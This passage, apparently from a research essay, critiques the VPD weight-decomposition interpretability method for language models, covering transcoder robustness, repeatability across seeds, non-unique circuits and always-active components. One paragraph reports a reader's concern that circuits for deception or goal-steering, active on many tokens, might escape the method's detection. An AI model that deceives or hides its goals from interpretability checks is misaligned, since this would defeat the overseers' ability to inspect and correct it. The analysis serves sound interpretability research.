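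Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason for caution in the VPD paper. In the theoretical construction with 64 circuits, groups of eight can share a single rank-one matrix. SPD lacks VPD's frequency penalty, so nothing in its loss would favor splitting these matrices. The published VPD results don't settle the question, because the decomposition uses an average of about 416 subcomponents per matrix, well below the width of 768.

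The two also disagreed about the matrix that carries information out of an MLP block. The reader feared that SPD would leave these matrices whole, which would make it of little use for transformers. The author expected networks to use them mostly as one global map, because reading out each circuit separately adds a lot of noise. Evidence from the language model fits neither view well. The subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues edited to change emoticons belongs to an outgoing matrix and has a narrow role. VPD can therefore split such a matrix, and at least one network seems to use its parts for different things.

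### Replacement layers that compensate for one another

Transcoders don't have to sum to any weights, so comparing them with VPD suggests what can go wrong without that constraint. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders end to end on the model's final output, using the same KL divergence as VPD. They then replaced all four MLP blocks at once under two conditions. In one, each transcoder received the activations that the original model would have produced. In the other, it received activations already altered by the transcoders before it. A faithful replacement should perform about equally well in both.

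Suppose a network doubles its input, x, and then triples the result, but the replacement for the first step outputs only 1.8x. If the second replacement trains on that output, it can learn to multiply by about 3.33, so the two together give the correct 6x. But given the original first step's output, 2x, the second replacement gives about 6.67x instead of 6x. It has learned to compensate for the first replacement's error and no longer does what the original second step did.

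The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for transcoders that each replace one block. VPD's range covers all three tests.

| Method | Clean inputs | Errors passed on | Only one block replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 | – |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 | – |
| Transcoders trained one block at a time | – | – | 0.13–0.19 |
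| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained one block at a time were the most robust, but inserting all four together still raised cross-entropy by 0.56 to 0.99. Cross-layer transcoders were as sensitive to a change of condition as the transcoders in the first two rows.

VPD performs worse than the best transcoders in the setting they were trained for. On clean inputs, transcoders with 16 active latents per block raised cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this gap as an expected drawback of faithfulness, because a model that has learned to compensate for particular errors will do better when those errors occur.

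The weight sum may not fully explain VPD's stability. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that VPD's training masks random selections of matrices, which already covers something like both clean and altered inputs. A fairer comparison would train transcoders while switching at random between the two. If they became as stable as VPD, varied training would explain the result. Even so, the existing comparison shows that a replacement can closely match a model's output in one setting without learning what the individual layers do.

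### Should intermediate activations match?

A decomposition might seem more trustworthy if its hidden activations also matched the original network's, but VPD doesn't train for this. Under random masks, the mean squared error of its hidden activations was 0.41. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a loss for this error, it fell by only about a fifth, to 0.33. With the importances as masks, the error in the main decomposition was 0.85.

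The argument against requiring a perfect match, which the APD paper also makes, is that some of each activation is noise from idle circuits. This argument is sound, but these figures don't measure how much of the error is noise. A mean squared error of 0.41 could be small or large depending on how much the activations normally vary, and an average doesn't distinguish lost noise from an altered intermediate result.

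VPD checks intermediate results indirectly. When it masks matrices in the first two layers and leaves the last two intact, the original later layers receive the altered activations. The output error rises if they use the part that changed and stays low otherwise. In the two-weight example, changing only the first weight from 2 to the substitute's 6 leaves the second at 3, so the output rises from 6x to 18x, which reveals the substitute. This seems a better test than matching every activation, because it penalizes only differences that affect the rest of the network.

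### Running the method again

Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If different seeds lead to the same components, that suggests the components are in the network and are not artifacts of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues compared five seeds by matching each component from one run with the most similar component in another and averaging the cosine similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every component had an exact counterpart.

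| What is compared | Similarity across seeds | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions (U) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions (V) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, end to end | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end to end | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained locally | 0.81 | – |
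| Cross-layer transcoders, trained locally | 0.61 | – |

Local training, which matches the activations at each layer, produces much more repeatable results than VPD, but transcoders trained on the final output do slightly worse than VPD's vectors.

The cosine similarity of 0.28 for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Here, 0.48 times 0.52 is only 0.25. The 0.28 is also far above the score before training. But most subcomponents clearly don't have close counterparts in another run. If some recurred exactly and the rest were no more alike than before training, only about 27% could be exact matches.

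Some of the disagreement could come from runs splitting the same component differently. For example, two runs could each divide the same plane into two pieces, one run along the axes and the other along the diagonals. Any two pieces from different runs would then have an absolute similarity of only 0.5, although each run's pieces add up to the same map. Grouping should remove such differences, yet the grouped components score only 0.32. Either the runs also differ in other ways or the grouping is poor, which is possible because Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully.

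They reply that there may be no single correct decomposition. Many decompositions might be equally faithful to one network, just as many settings of a network's weights can solve a task equally well. They consider repeatability desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness.

Repeatability doesn't establish faithfulness. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, normally gives the same pieces every time but ignores what the rest of the network does with them. The locally trained transcoders are also highly repeatable, yet they split features into narrow copies. But if we accept the reply, it is hard to count low similarity against VPD, even though the same scores would be expected if training had stopped at several different poor solutions. To tell whether that happened, researchers need to compare what the pieces do.

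### Several explanations of one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that explanations need not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

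Networks that behave the same way can also use different mechanisms, and even circuits of different sizes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that report with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. It measures circuit size as the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer, which it tests by copying those units' activations from another input and checking whether the output changes to match that input's answer. At a required success rate of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

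These networks are tiny, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar result in five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. For each model, the study ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency bands and three times on a mixed sample, which gave 75 circuits in total. Two runs on the same band often produced circuits with different connections. Their overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit, averaged between 0.385 and 0.795 depending on the model. Runs on different bands overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 less.

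The circuits for rare and common words looked slightly specialised, but functional tests found little sign of it. When the researchers added connections found in only one frequency band to the core shared by all bands, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band the connections came from. In the four larger models, connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Internal activations could also be swapped between bands. The tests could have missed very small effects, and they didn't cover individual token positions or features inside a component.

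A control experiment makes this negative result more credible. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different parts in six of these models. The procedure behind the negative result then detected this difference in both structure and function.

This makes the reply about VPD plausible, since low overlap can hide a shared mechanism, but it doesn't confirm the reply. The VPD scores compare only the geometry of the pieces, and ACDC chooses among existing units, while VPD has to construct its own. One could run a similar functional test on VPD by finding the pieces that two seeds use for bracket closing, deleting each set from the original weights, and checking whether the same predictions get worse. If they do, the seeds have probably divided one mechanism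 in two ways; otherwise, at least one account of bracket closing is incomplete.

### Components that are almost never removed

Masks can test a component only where the decomposition allows its removal. In attention, a query matrix and a key matrix together determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. In the language model's second layer, VPD marks one query subcomponent as needed at 96.7% of token positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%, so in a text of 512 tokens, the tests can freely mask the query subcomponent at only about 17 positions and the key subcomponent at about one.

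Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this pair makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Their evidence is good. The two pieces interact most strongly over short distances, and deleting the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Deleting most other query pieces had very little effect. But they had to delete the query piece where it is needed according to VPD, and no permitted mask does that.

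Such tests also can't tell whether always-needed pieces have been divided correctly. Suppose a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) contains two mechanisms that the network uses at every token. It could split in either of these ways:

(2, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 2)(0, 1)ᵀ

1.5 (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + 0.5 (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

Each split has two pieces that are both always needed, so every mask stays at 1. All the output errors are then zero and the penalties are equal, so the training objective does not favour the split that matches the real mechanisms.

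In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of subcomponents that did one job when the input pointed strongly along their read direction and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way. If the network needs such a subcomponent on nearly every input, masking will rarely reveal that it has two jobs.

A reader raised the general problem in a comment on the VPD announcement, asking whether the method depends on components mattering for only a few tokens. The reader was worried about circuits for deception or for steering towards a goal, which might be active on many tokens in a model after further training. One of VPD's developers pointed to the recent-token pair as evidence that the method can find parts in constant use. The developer accepted that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them on every token. If the network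 used them slightly less often, the developer said, separating them should lower the training loss, but the developer didn't know whether VPD could currently do this in practice.

VPD's penalties favor separating mechanisms that usually work together, but only very slightly. Suppose one mechanism works at every position and another at 90% of them. A decomposition that mixes them needs two pieces at every position, while one that separates them needs 1.9 on average. With VPD's coefficients and training batches of 32,768 positions, separating them lowers the combined importance and frequency penalties by about 0.0002. The two output losses total about 0.41, so a slight increase in either could cancel this benefit, which makes VPD least informative about the parts of a network that are used most often.

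### What known mechanisms can establish

Researchers can check a decomposition directly if they know the network's mechanisms in advance. A method that fails on such a network clearly has a problem. APD, for example, failed on some toy networks that SPD later decomposed correctly. Success is harder to interpret because a toy network may lack whatever makes language models difficult to decompose, as the results of training with random masks alone showed.

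Researchers can also misjudge what a toy network does. The network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons was supposed to test SPD on computation in superposition. Later work suggested that the network probably doesn't compute in superposition, and SPD's author agreed in the public comments that it was a weaker test than the team had hoped. SPD may still have decomposed the network correctly, but the result is weaker evidence of how SPD performs on the networks it was designed for.

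The control experiment with two copying rules is a better template for future benchmarks because its transformers learned their mechanisms through training, and the researchers confirmed by ablation that the mechanisms differed before testing the circuit method. A similar benchmark for VPD could train networks with two known mechanisms and vary how often both are needed, from half of all tokens to nearly every token. This would show how often both can be needed before VPD stops separating them. It still couldn't show that a language model has equally distinct mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of such mechanisms is a philosophical assumption for any network that isn't a toy.
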